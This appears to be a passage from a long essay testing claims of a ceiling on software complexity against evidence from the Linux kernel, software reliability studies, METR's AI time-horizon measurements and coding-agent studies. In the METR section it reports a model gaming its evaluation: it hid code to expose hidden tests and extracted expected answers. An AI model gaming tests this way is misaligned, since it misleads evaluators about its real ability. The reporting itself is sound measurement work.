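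The theorems were correct, and AlphaFold 2 did not contradict them, because it solved a different problem. Berger and Leighton's result covers every possible chain, including chains that no organism has ever made. Natural proteins are a special selection, since a cell has little use for a chain that does not fold reliably, and many natural chains fold in less than a second. If all folding were infeasible, living cells could not exist. AlphaFold 2 also used information that the theorems' model of folding leaves out. Its designers trained it on the many thousands of structures that biologists had already measured, and it compares each new sequence with related ones from other species, because two links that tend to change together over the course of evolution probably touch in the folded protein. Its output is an estimate, with no guarantee that it is the best fold. In Gwern's terms, the designers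 specialised, approximated and changed the problem.

AlphaFold 2 leaves much of the original difficulty unsolved. It predicts a protein's final shape but not how the chain folds into it. It generally gives one shape, although many proteins switch between several and some have long stretches with no fixed shape. It is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, and it was not designed to predict how a single mutation affects stability. It also does not find the best fold for an arbitrary chain on a grid, which is as hard as it was in 1998. AlphaFold 2 shows that biologists can get useful predictions from a sequence despite the hardness proofs, but not that computers can now simulate how proteins behave.

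### A checklist for hardness proofs

1. Compare the problem in the theorem with the problem in the headline. If the proof covers every possible distribution, sequence or map, ask whether the hard ones turn up in practice.
2. Find out whether the proof concerns exact answers or approximate ones, and the worst case or the typical one.
3. Look for resources that the argument holds fixed, as Naam's model did with computing, and work it again with those resources growing.
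4. Ask for a size. A growth rate becomes a practical limit only when someone gives the value of n that matters and the cost of reaching it.
5. List the unproven assumptions. P ≠ NP is a reasonable one, while a definition of "human-like" that is missing from the proof is a more serious gap.
6. Replace the task with one that computers already do, such as naming objects in photographs. If the proof still goes through, it proves too much.
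7. Do the same with nature. If the proof would also rule out human brains, children who learn to talk or proteins that fold, its proponent has to say what they have that a machine could not be given.

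## Checking whether large software has stopped growing or working

No theorem sets a maximum size for the programs people can write and maintain, so only measurements can show whether Lanier's ceiling exists. Engineers had studied the difficulty for decades before he named it.

### Parnas, Brooks and Lehman

In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US government on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles, and explained why in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. If a bridge carries its heaviest load, engineers can infer that it will carry lighter ones, because steel responds smoothly to changes in load. Software moves between separate states, and a correct result in one state doesn't guarantee a correct result in another. A program with 100 independent on-off settings has about 10³⁰ states, and a computer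 testing a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. People therefore learn to trust a large program by using it and repairing what goes wrong. The first realistic test of the shield would have been a nuclear attack, which would have left no time for repairs.

The government never built the full shield, so nobody can check Parnas's prediction. Israel's Iron Dome rocket defence has been in combat use since 2011, but it doesn't refute the prediction, because its makers have been able to correct the software between attacks.

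In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Fred Brooks, who had managed IBM's OS/360 operating system, separated essential complexity, which belongs to the problem itself, from accidental difficulties such as awkward languages and slow machines. If accidental difficulties take up a share *a* of all the work, a tool that removed them all would multiply productivity by 1/(1 − *a*). A tenfold gain is therefore possible only if they take up at least 90 per cent of the work, and Brooks thought earlier tools had already brought the share below that. He predicted that no single technique would bring a tenfold gain in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years, and in a 1995 review he found no exception. Lanier was more hopeful in one respect. He blamed exact protocols, which are a design choice, so in Brooks's terms much of the difficulty was accidental and a new architecture could remove it.

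Meir Lehman and Laszlo Belady studied successive releases of OS/360, and from 1974 Lehman set out what he called laws of software evolution. People have to keep changing a program that is in real use, or it becomes less and less satisfactory. As they change it, it becomes more complex unless they do extra work to simplify it. The word "unless" makes this law hard to refute, since anyone can explain a manageable old program by assuming that its owners did the extra work. Lehman's colleague Władysław Turski proposed a model that is easier to test. If S is the size of a program and E is a constant amount of effort per release, then:

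next size = S + E/S²

Under this rule, once a program has doubled in size, each release adds only a quarter as much as before. A program that started small and took 20 releases to reach its present size would need about 140 more to double. Its growth would keep slowing but never stop, so even this pessimistic model sets no upper limit on size.

### Scoring 10 million and 30 million lines

Lanier gave figures for the limit in interviews, but second-hand reports of them differ. Sky Lemon (2003), in *Interview with Jaron Lanier on "Phenotropic" Development*, quoted him as telling Sun Microsystems' website that programmers using their present methods would never get beyond "about 10 million lines of code", even on much faster processors. Workbench's *Jaron Lanier tells coders to start from scratch* gave the limit as 30 million. An OSNews post about another Sun interview gave a range of 20 to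 30 million lines, but only for programs without bugs, and much smaller programs also have bugs.

| Software | Size in lines | Above 10 million? | Above 30 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows XP, 2002 | 45 million | Yes | Yes |
| Visual Studio, by 2017 | More than 55 million | Yes | Yes |
| Linux kernel, November 2026, every line | 41.6 million | Yes | Yes |
| The same, without comments and blank lines | 31.4 million | Yes | Just |
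| The same, also without one driver's generated files | About 27 million | Yes | No |

The Windows figure comes from the 2002 article *Why Software Is So Bad*, so Microsoft had passed both limits before Lanier's interview. The figure for Visual Studio, Microsoft's toolkit for programmers, comes from Chris Granger, a former lead on it, quoted in The Daily Parker's *Hidden complexity in software could be a problem* (2017). Microsoft keeps this code private, so outsiders cannot check what either number includes.

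Anyone can check the Linux kernel, the operating system's central program, because its code is public. The kernel had about 6 million lines at the end of 2003 and passed 10 million in 2008. Phoronix's *Linux 7.4 Merge Window Saw Nearly 20k Commits* gives the count for November 2026. Lanier made an exception for software of a different kind, but the kernel doesn't qualify because more than 90 per cent of its code is still in C, a language from the early 1970s, and its parts still connect through exact protocols. The 10-million-line limit was therefore wrong. prog21's *Simplicity is Wonderful, But Not a Requirement* adds Apple's OS X as a third counterexample, after Windows and Linux.

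The 30-million-line limit is harder to judge, and the answer depends on how people count. The blogger sk, in *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, ran four counting programs on one copy of the kernel and got totals from 40.4 to 43.2 million. The program with the lowest count skipped more than two million lines describing hardware by default, while the one with the highest included every file, even images. Such differences can move a milestone by a year. Leemhuis, in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*, announced that the kernel had reached 40 million lines before mid-2025, but a Phoronix count that SoylentNews reposted in April 2026 was still below that total.

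Some of these lines were also generated automatically. The kernel's largest driver, which controls AMD's graphics chips, had about 6 million lines in early 2026, and Root.cz's *AMDGPU s AMDKFD přesahují 6 miliónů řádků zdrojového kódu* put the automatically generated part at 4.4 million. Without those lines, the kernel's code falls back below 30 million lines. The case against the higher limit therefore rests mainly on Microsoft's unverified totals.

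### How fast the kernel grows

Size alone does not show whether growth is slowing. Leemhuis found that the Linux kernel doubled from 20 to 40 million lines in just under ten years, with each version adding about 400,000 lines on average. Under Turski's rule, the additions would have fallen to a quarter of their initial size by the end of that period. Instead, sk measured an increase of about 563,000 lines in a single cycle in 2026. By 2000, Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu had already found that Linux was growing faster than linearly, contrary to what Lehman's work on commercial systems had led them to expect.

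The amount of work in each version has been much steadier. Developers submit most of their changes in a "merge window" of about two weeks, and Phoronix's *The Linux 7.4 Merge Window Is Easily The Largest In Kernel History* counted the changes in every window since 2011. The average was about 12,400 for the 4.x versions, which began in 2015, and about 13,100 for both the 5.x and the 6.x versions, which ended in early 2026. These averages fit well with another of Lehman's laws, that the rate of work on a program stays roughly constant over its lifetime.

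The merge window for Linux 7.4, in autumn 2026, brought in 19,671 changes. It's FOSS's *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge* reports that project leader Linus Torvalds attributes the surge mainly to AI tools, so the latest figures don't cleanly measure what people can do without them. The older figures are enough to show that the kernel has grown more slowly than hardware has improved. The kernel doubled, whereas computing per dollar grows about a hundredfold in ten years under the version of Moore's Law that Lanier cited.

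### What counts as one program

Readers of Sky Lemon's post on the website Slashdot saw the weakness of a line limit. One pointed out that linking two 10-million-line programs makes a 20-million-line program. Another wrote that many applications already depended on well over 10 million lines of code, but their developers never had to worry about the total because other people maintained the underlying operating system and database.

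The division of labour works because it reduces the number of ways that parts can affect one another. A thousand parts that can all affect one another have 499,500 possible links. If engineers group them into 100 modules of 10 parts, and each module deals with the others only through a single interface, there are 45 possible links inside each module, or 4,500 in all, and 4,950 between modules. The total of 9,450 is about 2 per cent of the original number.

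With 10,000 parts, a single layer of modules is no longer enough, because 1,000 modules have 499,500 possible links between them. Engineers can put the modules into 100 groups of 10. That leaves 45,000 links between parts in the same module, 4,500 between modules in the same group and 4,950 between groups, for a total of 54,450. Multiplying the number of parts by ten now multiplies the number of links by about six, instead of by a hundred as it would without modules. Parnas recommended this kind of design in 1972. He called it information hiding, because each module should conceal the decisions that its makers are most likely to change.

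Much of the Linux kernel's size comes from this structure. More than half of its code is drivers, each for a particular kind of hardware, and most are largely independent of one another. A computer loads only the drivers for its own hardware. A reasonable test of whether code forms one program is whether an error in any part can stop all the rest while it runs. By that test, the kernel on a typical laptop is far smaller than 27 million lines, and Windows XP was a collection of programs.

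Google's code is a more extreme case. Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg reported in 2016 that nearly all the company's engineers shared one repository, which held about two billion lines of code in January 2015. On a typical working day, people made about 16,000 changes to it and automated systems made another 24,000. The repository contains separate programs, such as Google's search engine and its email service, so its size doesn't show that a single program can grow that large. But the engineers depended on one another's code and could change an interface and everything that used it at the same time, which is the kind of coordination Lanier expected to become impossible.

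In a smaller example, Linux 7.2 removes strncpy, an error-prone function for copying text, after six years of work, according to Phoronix's *Linux 7.2-rc1 Released*. Lanier had called it effectively impossible to revise an interface that many people rely on. Removing this small one was slow enough to support his complaint about lock-in, but it does not support his conclusion that "thinking will stop".

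Nobody has shown that a team can maintain 10 million lines in which every part depends closely on every other, and engineers avoid building such programs. That does not make Lanier's figure correct, because he was writing about large programs as people actually built them, and in 2002 people were already using modules and exact interfaces.

### Whether the large programs work

A ceiling could also appear as worsening quality. In his 2003 essay, Lanier wrote that the costs, delays and failure rates of giant projects, and the losses from software faults, were "all increasing precipitously". *Why Software Is So Bad* reported that many software engineers thought quality was getting worse. Neither piece supports its claim with a measured trend.

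In 2001, Andy Chou and colleagues used an automatic checker to look for certain kinds of mistakes in the Linux kernel, and found that drivers contained up to seven times as many of some kinds as other code. Nicolas Palix and colleagues repeated the check on versions from late 2003 to early 2010. The kernel more than doubled in size over those years, while the number of faults per line fell. Drivers still contained the most faults, but their rate had dropped below that of some other parts. The checker could not find every kind of mistake, and a falling rate in a growing program can leave the total number unchanged. Still, if the kernel had been nearing the largest size its developers could manage, the rate should have risen.

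Lanier's claim about brittleness needs a different test, because a program with few faults can still fail completely when it meets one. In *Jaron's World*, he wrote that changing a single bit might crash a program, and that programmers who alter code get "shockingly random" results. Eric Schulte and colleagues measured something close to this in 2014 by making random changes to the code of 22 programs. More than 30 per cent of the altered versions still passed all their tests, though some of those changes may have done harm that the tests missed. Even so, software tolerates more damage than Lanier suggested, although most of the changes broke something.

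CrowdStrike's failure on 19 July 2024 fits his description almost exactly. The company's security program, Falcon, runs inside the core of Windows and reads data files that specify which threats to look for. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, one type of file could refer to 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. Earlier files had never checked the twenty-first input, but the one sent out that morning did, so Falcon read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, fewer than 1 per cent of those running Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines kept crashing as they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

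Here a number differed by one between two parts of a program, and this caused a total stop. The damage spread as far as it did partly because CrowdStrike had sent the file to all its customers at once. The company later promised to release such files in stages. A trial on a few thousand machines would probably have exposed the mistake.

Other software has run for long periods with very few faults. Kurzweil mentioned aircraft landing and critical care but gave no data on reliability or cost. Both kinds of data exist for the US space shuttle's flight software. In 1996 the journalist Charles Fishman reported that it had about 420,000 lines and that each of the last three versions had contained one known error. The group that maintained it had 260 people and a budget of $35 million a year, or about $83 per line. At that rate, maintaining today's Linux kernel would cost about $2.6 billion a year.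 This record supports Lanier's concession that engineers could approximate reliable and modifiable software at great expense.

Large online services use a cheaper method, running the same software on many machines so that others take over when one fails. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), by Google engineers, describes setting an explicit target for each service, such as 99.99 per cent availability, which allows about 53 minutes of failure a year. Lanier asked for computers that were "almost completely reliable almost all the time", and these services come close to that without the new architecture he thought necessary. Copies protect a service against broken machines and chance errors, but not against a mistake that every copy contains, like the one in the CrowdStrike file.

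### Late, over budget and abandoned projects

People who think software is in crisis often cite the Standish Group, a consultancy. Its first *CHAOS* report, in 1994, classed 16 per cent of projects as successful, 53 per cent as "challenged" and 31 per cent as cancelled. In 2009 the shares were 32, 44 and 24 per cent. Taken at face value, the figures contradict Lanier's claim that failure was rising steeply.

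The Standish figures are too weak to support either side. Standish counted a project as successful only if it finished on time, within budget and with all the features in the original plan, so the classification measures forecasts more than software. A team that estimates $1 million and spends $1.1 million is "challenged", but if it had estimated $3 million, it would have counted as successful. Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef applied the Standish definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 projects and concluded in 2010 that the resulting figures were meaningless, because they mostly reflected each organisation's tendency to estimate high or low. Standish's average cost overrun of 189 per cent also looks far too high. Magne Jørgensen and Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold compared it in 2006 with other surveys, which put the average overrun at about 33 per cent.

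In 2011, Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier found that 1,471 information technology projects overran their budgets by an average of 27 per cent, but one in six overran by an average of 200 per cent. If both averages give every project equal weight, the other five-sixths must have come in about 8 per cent under budget on average, so most projects went roughly to plan. In a later study of more than 5,000 projects, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the worst overruns follow a power law, which means that a few extreme cases are big enough to make any average unreliable.

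One would expect this pattern if many interdependent parts sometimes fail together, but complexity is not the only possible cause. The American Scholar's *The Software Wars* compares software development to military procurement and describes a 1980s consulting firm that made its money by selling its staff's time. Such a firm has little reason to keep a project short. To support a ceiling, the data would also need to show the biggest projects getting worse over the years, which these studies do not establish.

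### Kurzweil's six-year doubling

Kurzweil estimated in *One Half an Argument* that software productivity doubles every six years. At that rate, it grows by 2^(10/6), or about 3.2 times, per decade, and about 18 times from 2001 to 2026. His estimate is compatible with Brooks's prediction that no single technique would bring a tenfold gain in ten years. Kurzweil was counting the combined effect of all techniques, and at his rate a tenfold gain takes about 20 years.

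As evidence, he compared his small teams with the larger ones of 25 years earlier. The older teams had a dozen people working for a year, or 144 person-months. The newer ones had three people working for three months or four people for four months, which is 9 or 16 person-months. Productivity therefore rose by a factor of 9 to 16, doubling every six to eight years. The estimate fits this anecdote, but the anecdote is one developer's memory of different teams that built different things.

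Lines of code per programmer would be a poor check. Barry Boehm's COCOMO model, fitted to records of real projects, estimates effort from the number of lines. For a program of 100,000 lines, the original 1981 equations give about 300 to 900 person-months, depending on the type of project. A revision in 2000 gives about 465 for an average project. Kurzweil's rate would have cut the effort to a ninth in those 19 years. Programmers plainly did not get nine times faster at writing lines, but each line may have accomplished more because of newer languages and ready-made libraries.

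A better measure would hold the task constant instead of the code. Researchers could write a detailed specification with acceptance tests, then give it to similar teams, some using the tools of 2001 and others those of 2026. If Kurzweil's figure is right, a task that takes 18 person-months with the older tools should take about one with the newer ones. The result would depend heavily on whether the teams could use existing components. An online shop might show a gain of far more than 18 times, since most of it is already available to download, while a new kind of medical simulation might show very little. Until someone makes this comparison across many kinds of task, Kurzweil's figure remains a plausible guess.

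### Which ceiling survives

The claim that programs cannot grow past a fixed size is false. Linux passed 10 million lines and kept growing by roughly constant amounts, and its faults per line fell over the years that Palix and colleagues checked. The stricter version of Lanier's claim, that the largest maintainable program stopped growing around 2002, also looks false, though a complete test would need data on the effort each change took, which is missing from these sources.

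There is much better evidence that larger programs take more work per line. In COCOMO, effort grows with the number of lines raised to a power between 1.05 and 1.20, so a program ten times as large takes between 11 and 16 times as much work. Faster processors do not remove this extra work, but it does not rise steeply enough at any size to stop programs from growing. Parnas's narrower limit also still holds, because people have no good way to trust a large program in conditions that they cannot try out beforehand.

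Modules keep the penalty small, so Lanier's argument is strongest where programmers can't choose the boundaries between modules. The designers of an operating system can divide it where little traffic will cross between parts, but researchers who simulate a heart and a lung have to accept the connections that evolution left. If those connections are dense, the total may be closer to 499,500 links than to 9,450, and the record of Linux is then a poor guide to how hard the program will be to write.

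## Checking whether learned systems and coding agents lift the ceiling

Researchers who join a simulated heart to a simulated lung cannot choose where the connections run, but they may not have to write them by hand. They could train a neural network on measurements of real organs or have an AI system write and maintain ordinary code. Each method challenges a different premise of Lanier's argument. A trained network avoids the exact rules that make software brittle. Code written by an AI system still has those rules, but the system adds to the amount of analysis available, which Lanier thought was limited by the abilities of human engineers.

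### Training in place of rules

Suppose a program has to detect heartbeats in a pressure signal. A written rule might report a beat whenever the pressure passes 100 units, so a reading of 99.9 would produce no beat. A neural network instead calculates the probability of a beat by combining its inputs with many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the computer compares the network's answer for each of many examples with the correct one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The trained network will usually give nearly the same probability for 99.9 as for 100.1, because each step of its calculation is continuous. A network therefore has some of the smoothness that Parnas found lacking in software, at least for inputs that resemble its training data.

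Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), wrote the best-known history of this change in his short 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision began by building in what they knew about the task. This helped for a while, but search and learning, two general methods that could use more computing, eventually overtook this approach. For example, the chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search rather than a human understanding of the game.

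Sutton picked four successes and did not measure rates of progress, so his essay is better evidence about the direction of AI research than about its speed. That same year, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that people had still designed the networks, including the structure that lets an image network recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. AlphaFold 2 fits both accounts because it learned from thousands of measured proteins, but its designers also built in some geometry.

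### What Lanier and Kurzweil had proposed

In 2003 Lanier thought that people could in theory convert between protocols and patterns, but often lacked the mathematics or would need impossibly large computers. Companies have since built very large computers, and training has supplied much of the missing mathematics. But his face tracker still belonged to the older tradition that Sutton described. Its designers chose the mathematical features, called wavelets, that broke up the image, whereas a modern network learns its own features. The software then compared the result with a stored collection of known faces.

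Developers mostly built single large networks instead of Lanier's small modules, and they connected these networks to other software through ordinary protocols. Lanier hoped that surfaces would replace exact code. The nearest thing to his proposal may be an AI system that operates another program by looking at the screen, but AI systems have been relatively weak at this. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, found that the tasks AI could manage were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software work, partly because of poor perception.

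Kurzweil was right to back neural networks, but less accurate about where their designs would come from. He stressed that the brain is made up of hundreds of differently organised regions rather than one big neural net, and he expected engineers to copy those regions. His example was Lloyd Watts's software model of more than a dozen regions involved in hearing, which helped a speech recogniser pick out one speaker from background noise. Today's language models are instead based on the transformer, a general-purpose network that Google researchers published in 2017, and developers train them mostly on text.

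### Opacity and strange errors

A programmer who finds a wrong threshold in the heartbeat rule can correct it by changing one line. A network with billions of weights cannot be corrected this way, because no single weight stands for the threshold. Engineers have to train the network further, which may change its behaviour on other inputs. Kurzweil had praised self-organising systems for behaviour that their designers could not predict, but that unpredictability is a drawback for an engineer responsible for a heart monitor.

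A small change in the input can also cause a large change in a network's output. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph that a network classified as a panda with 58 per cent confidence. They added a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and the network then classified it as a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence. Random noise of the same strength would probably have made little difference, but they had calculated the pattern to shift thousands of pixels at once, each in the direction that would increase the network's error. Lanier expected pattern recognition to tolerate constant minor errors, and it generally does when the errors are random. It is less dependable when someone chooses the errors, or when the input is unlike anything in the training data.

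Lanier's limit on explicit analysis therefore does not apply to trained networks, but they have not clearly met his standard of being both reliable and open to change. Engineers now test a program's behaviour instead of reading the program, so they again face Parnas's problem of trusting it in conditions that nobody has tried.

### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI that writes code produces the same kind of software that people do, with the same exact interfaces. The question is then how large a job it can do. METR measures this with a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

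1. Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt a set of self-contained tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so two people who need one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. If there are no reliable times, an expert estimates the length.
2. An AI agent, a model with tools and the ability to work through many steps, attempts each task several times. Software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
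3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success to task length. If t is the length of a task and h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through one half, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it passes through 0.8.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent running it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the code, like a freshly hired contractor, so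 someone who already knew the project would usually need less time.

### The latest figures

The original set, from March 2025, had 170 tasks. The figures below come from Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of 228 tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January 2026. The first four rows predate a correction in March that lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 per cent.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
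|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

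The rows for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol come from an evaluation METR (2026) published in June. In some attempts, the model exploited flaws in the tests. For example, in one task it hid code in a draft submission to expose the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. The horizon changed by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR scored these attempts. The upper end of the widest interval, 11,400 hours, is nearly six years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures robust and judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

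METR warned in May 2026 that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable when measured with these tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. None takes more than 30 hours. Once a model completes most of the long tasks, there are too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate falls to one half, so the estimate depends on the shape of the curve that METR assumes. A few tasks can also change the estimate considerably. In March, METR (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full set and 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. Strong results on a few machine-learning tasks caused nearly all the difference.

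The growth rate is more robust than any single horizon estimate. On the revised tasks, the 50% horizon doubled about every 131 days from 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, and about every 89 days from 2024. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. If every task takes people half as long as METR estimates, every horizon halves and the growth rate stays the same. A bias that grows with task length would change the growth rate. Such a bias could arise if METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

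Equal multiples of human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for an AI, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the difficulty of the tasks for 26 AI systems and found that it hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the measured growth as models passed through that range may reflect the time scale more than improvement in the models.

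METR's further update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker where the work required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

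### A reliability example

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs that nobody checks. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate what happens at higher rates. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work. Its success rate then halves with every additional h minutes, where h is the 50% horizon:

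chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

Setting the probability of success to 0.8 gives t/h = ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or about 0.322, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. As a rough check, if three stretches of work each have an 80% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about one half.

On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. From that figure, Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. Claude failed on short tasks far more often than Ord's model would suggest.

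Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who added a second number, k, to the formula:

chance of success = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6. The table applies both versions to Opus 4.5.

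| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | Falling rate, k = 0.6 | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 44 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 15 seconds | none |

The falling rate explains most of the gap, but Ord remained puzzled by Opus 4.5. Part of the rest may come from how METR fits its curve. An agent that occasionally fails a very easy task flattens the fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR demonstrated this with Opus 4.6 by changing the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to all successes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. Until March, a mistake in METR's calculation had also made the curves too flat.

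The failure rate can fall as agents work even if they don't become more careful. This happens when some kinds of task are easy for an agent, others are nearly impossible, and the rate is averaged over all of them. GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others, which suggests that difficulty does vary this much.

The gap also doesn't show that AI is less dependable than people. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.37 for people, which would give a person with the same 50% horizon an 80% horizon of under 14 minutes. However, that estimate mixes people of different ability, which flattens the human curve. Reliability was also still improving, as Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour on the revised tasks.

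The 99 per cent row matters most for unsupervised work, but it is the least certain. The two versions of Ord's model differ by a factor of about 17 in that row. METR estimates that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, and that far fewer than 1 per cent of those tasks could contain errors. Nobody has such a collection, so claims that agents are ready for jobs requiring 99 per cent reliability need other evidence.

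### Why coding benchmarks broke down

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, was for a time the standard test of coding ability. It contains 500 problems from real open-source projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and writes a repair. Software then checks the model's repair by running tests taken from the developers' own repair.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. A test can, for instance, require a function name that appears in the developers' fix but not in the description of the bug. The auditors also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model's score therefore no longer measures how well it programs, because bad tests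 lower it and memorised problems raise it. The research group Epoch AI rated the benchmark as flawed in September.

Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro in 2025, with 1,865 longer problems, some of them from private code to reduce the risk that models had memorised the answers. Auditors have since found flaws in this benchmark too. Its grading still depends on how completely someone has written down what a correct repair must do.

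Code can also pass automatic tests and still be unfit to add to a project. In a study METR published in March 2026, maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed the tests, and would have rejected about half of them. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so the proportion may be lower now.

### Coding agents in real projects

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In July 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, reported that AI agents had ported it in 11 days. The port came to 535,496 lines, or nearly 49,000 a day. For a new program of that size, the 1981 COCOMO equations predict about 1,800 to 6,800 person-months of work.

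The comparison favors the agents because a port rewrites an existing program in another language, so the old version specifies what the new one should do, and its tests can check the result. Sumner also had an interest in the outcome, since the AI company Anthropic had bought Bun the previous December. Even so, the port is strong evidence against part of Lanier's argument. He thought that established software would become too expensive to replace, but the port took less than two weeks. The new version still has to behave as existing users expect. Agents can make the code behind an interface easy to replace, but that doesn't make it easier to change the interface itself when thousands of other programs depend on it.

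Ordinary development shows smaller gains. In early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. They knew their projects well, and the tools are now old. In a later round, developers from the original group appeared to be about 18 per cent faster with AI, but the confidence interval included no change. METR also found that developers were avoiding tasks they did not want to do without AI, which probably hid some of the benefit.

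The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared developers' coding activity with the software that reached users. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. Activity can rise just because an agent saves its work in smaller pieces, so releases measure output better. Downloads are limited by how much software people want, so they could stay flat even if programmers became much more productive.

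Studies of maintainability have reached different results, partly because they cover different periods. Markus Borg and colleagues ran an experiment in 2025 with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. One group added a feature to a small web application, some with AI and some without. Other developers then extended that code without AI. The code written with AI was no harder to extend, so a single AI-assisted change does not necessarily make software harder to maintain.

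Hao He and colleagues compared about 800 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that did not. The adopting projects added code several times faster in the first month, but the gain disappeared within about two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30 per cent and the code's complexity by about 40 per cent, and both increases lasted. The researchers linked the extra complexity to the later slowdown. Projects chose whether to adopt Cursor, so this is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised experiment would give, but it matches Lehman's law of growing complexity. Agents can also simplify code, if someone asks them to and can tell whether the change worked.

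In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that agents complete much shorter tasks in daily work than METR's trend implies. He finds that the length of the tasks that agents could complete with 80 per cent success on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts he examined had predicted. He attributes the gap to benchmarks that favour well-defined problems, and METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. But staff choose which jobs to give an agent. If they hand over messier ones as models improve, the success rate on internal work will rise more slowly than the models' ability. A fair comparison would give old and new models the same sample of internal jobs.

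### Where the bottleneck went

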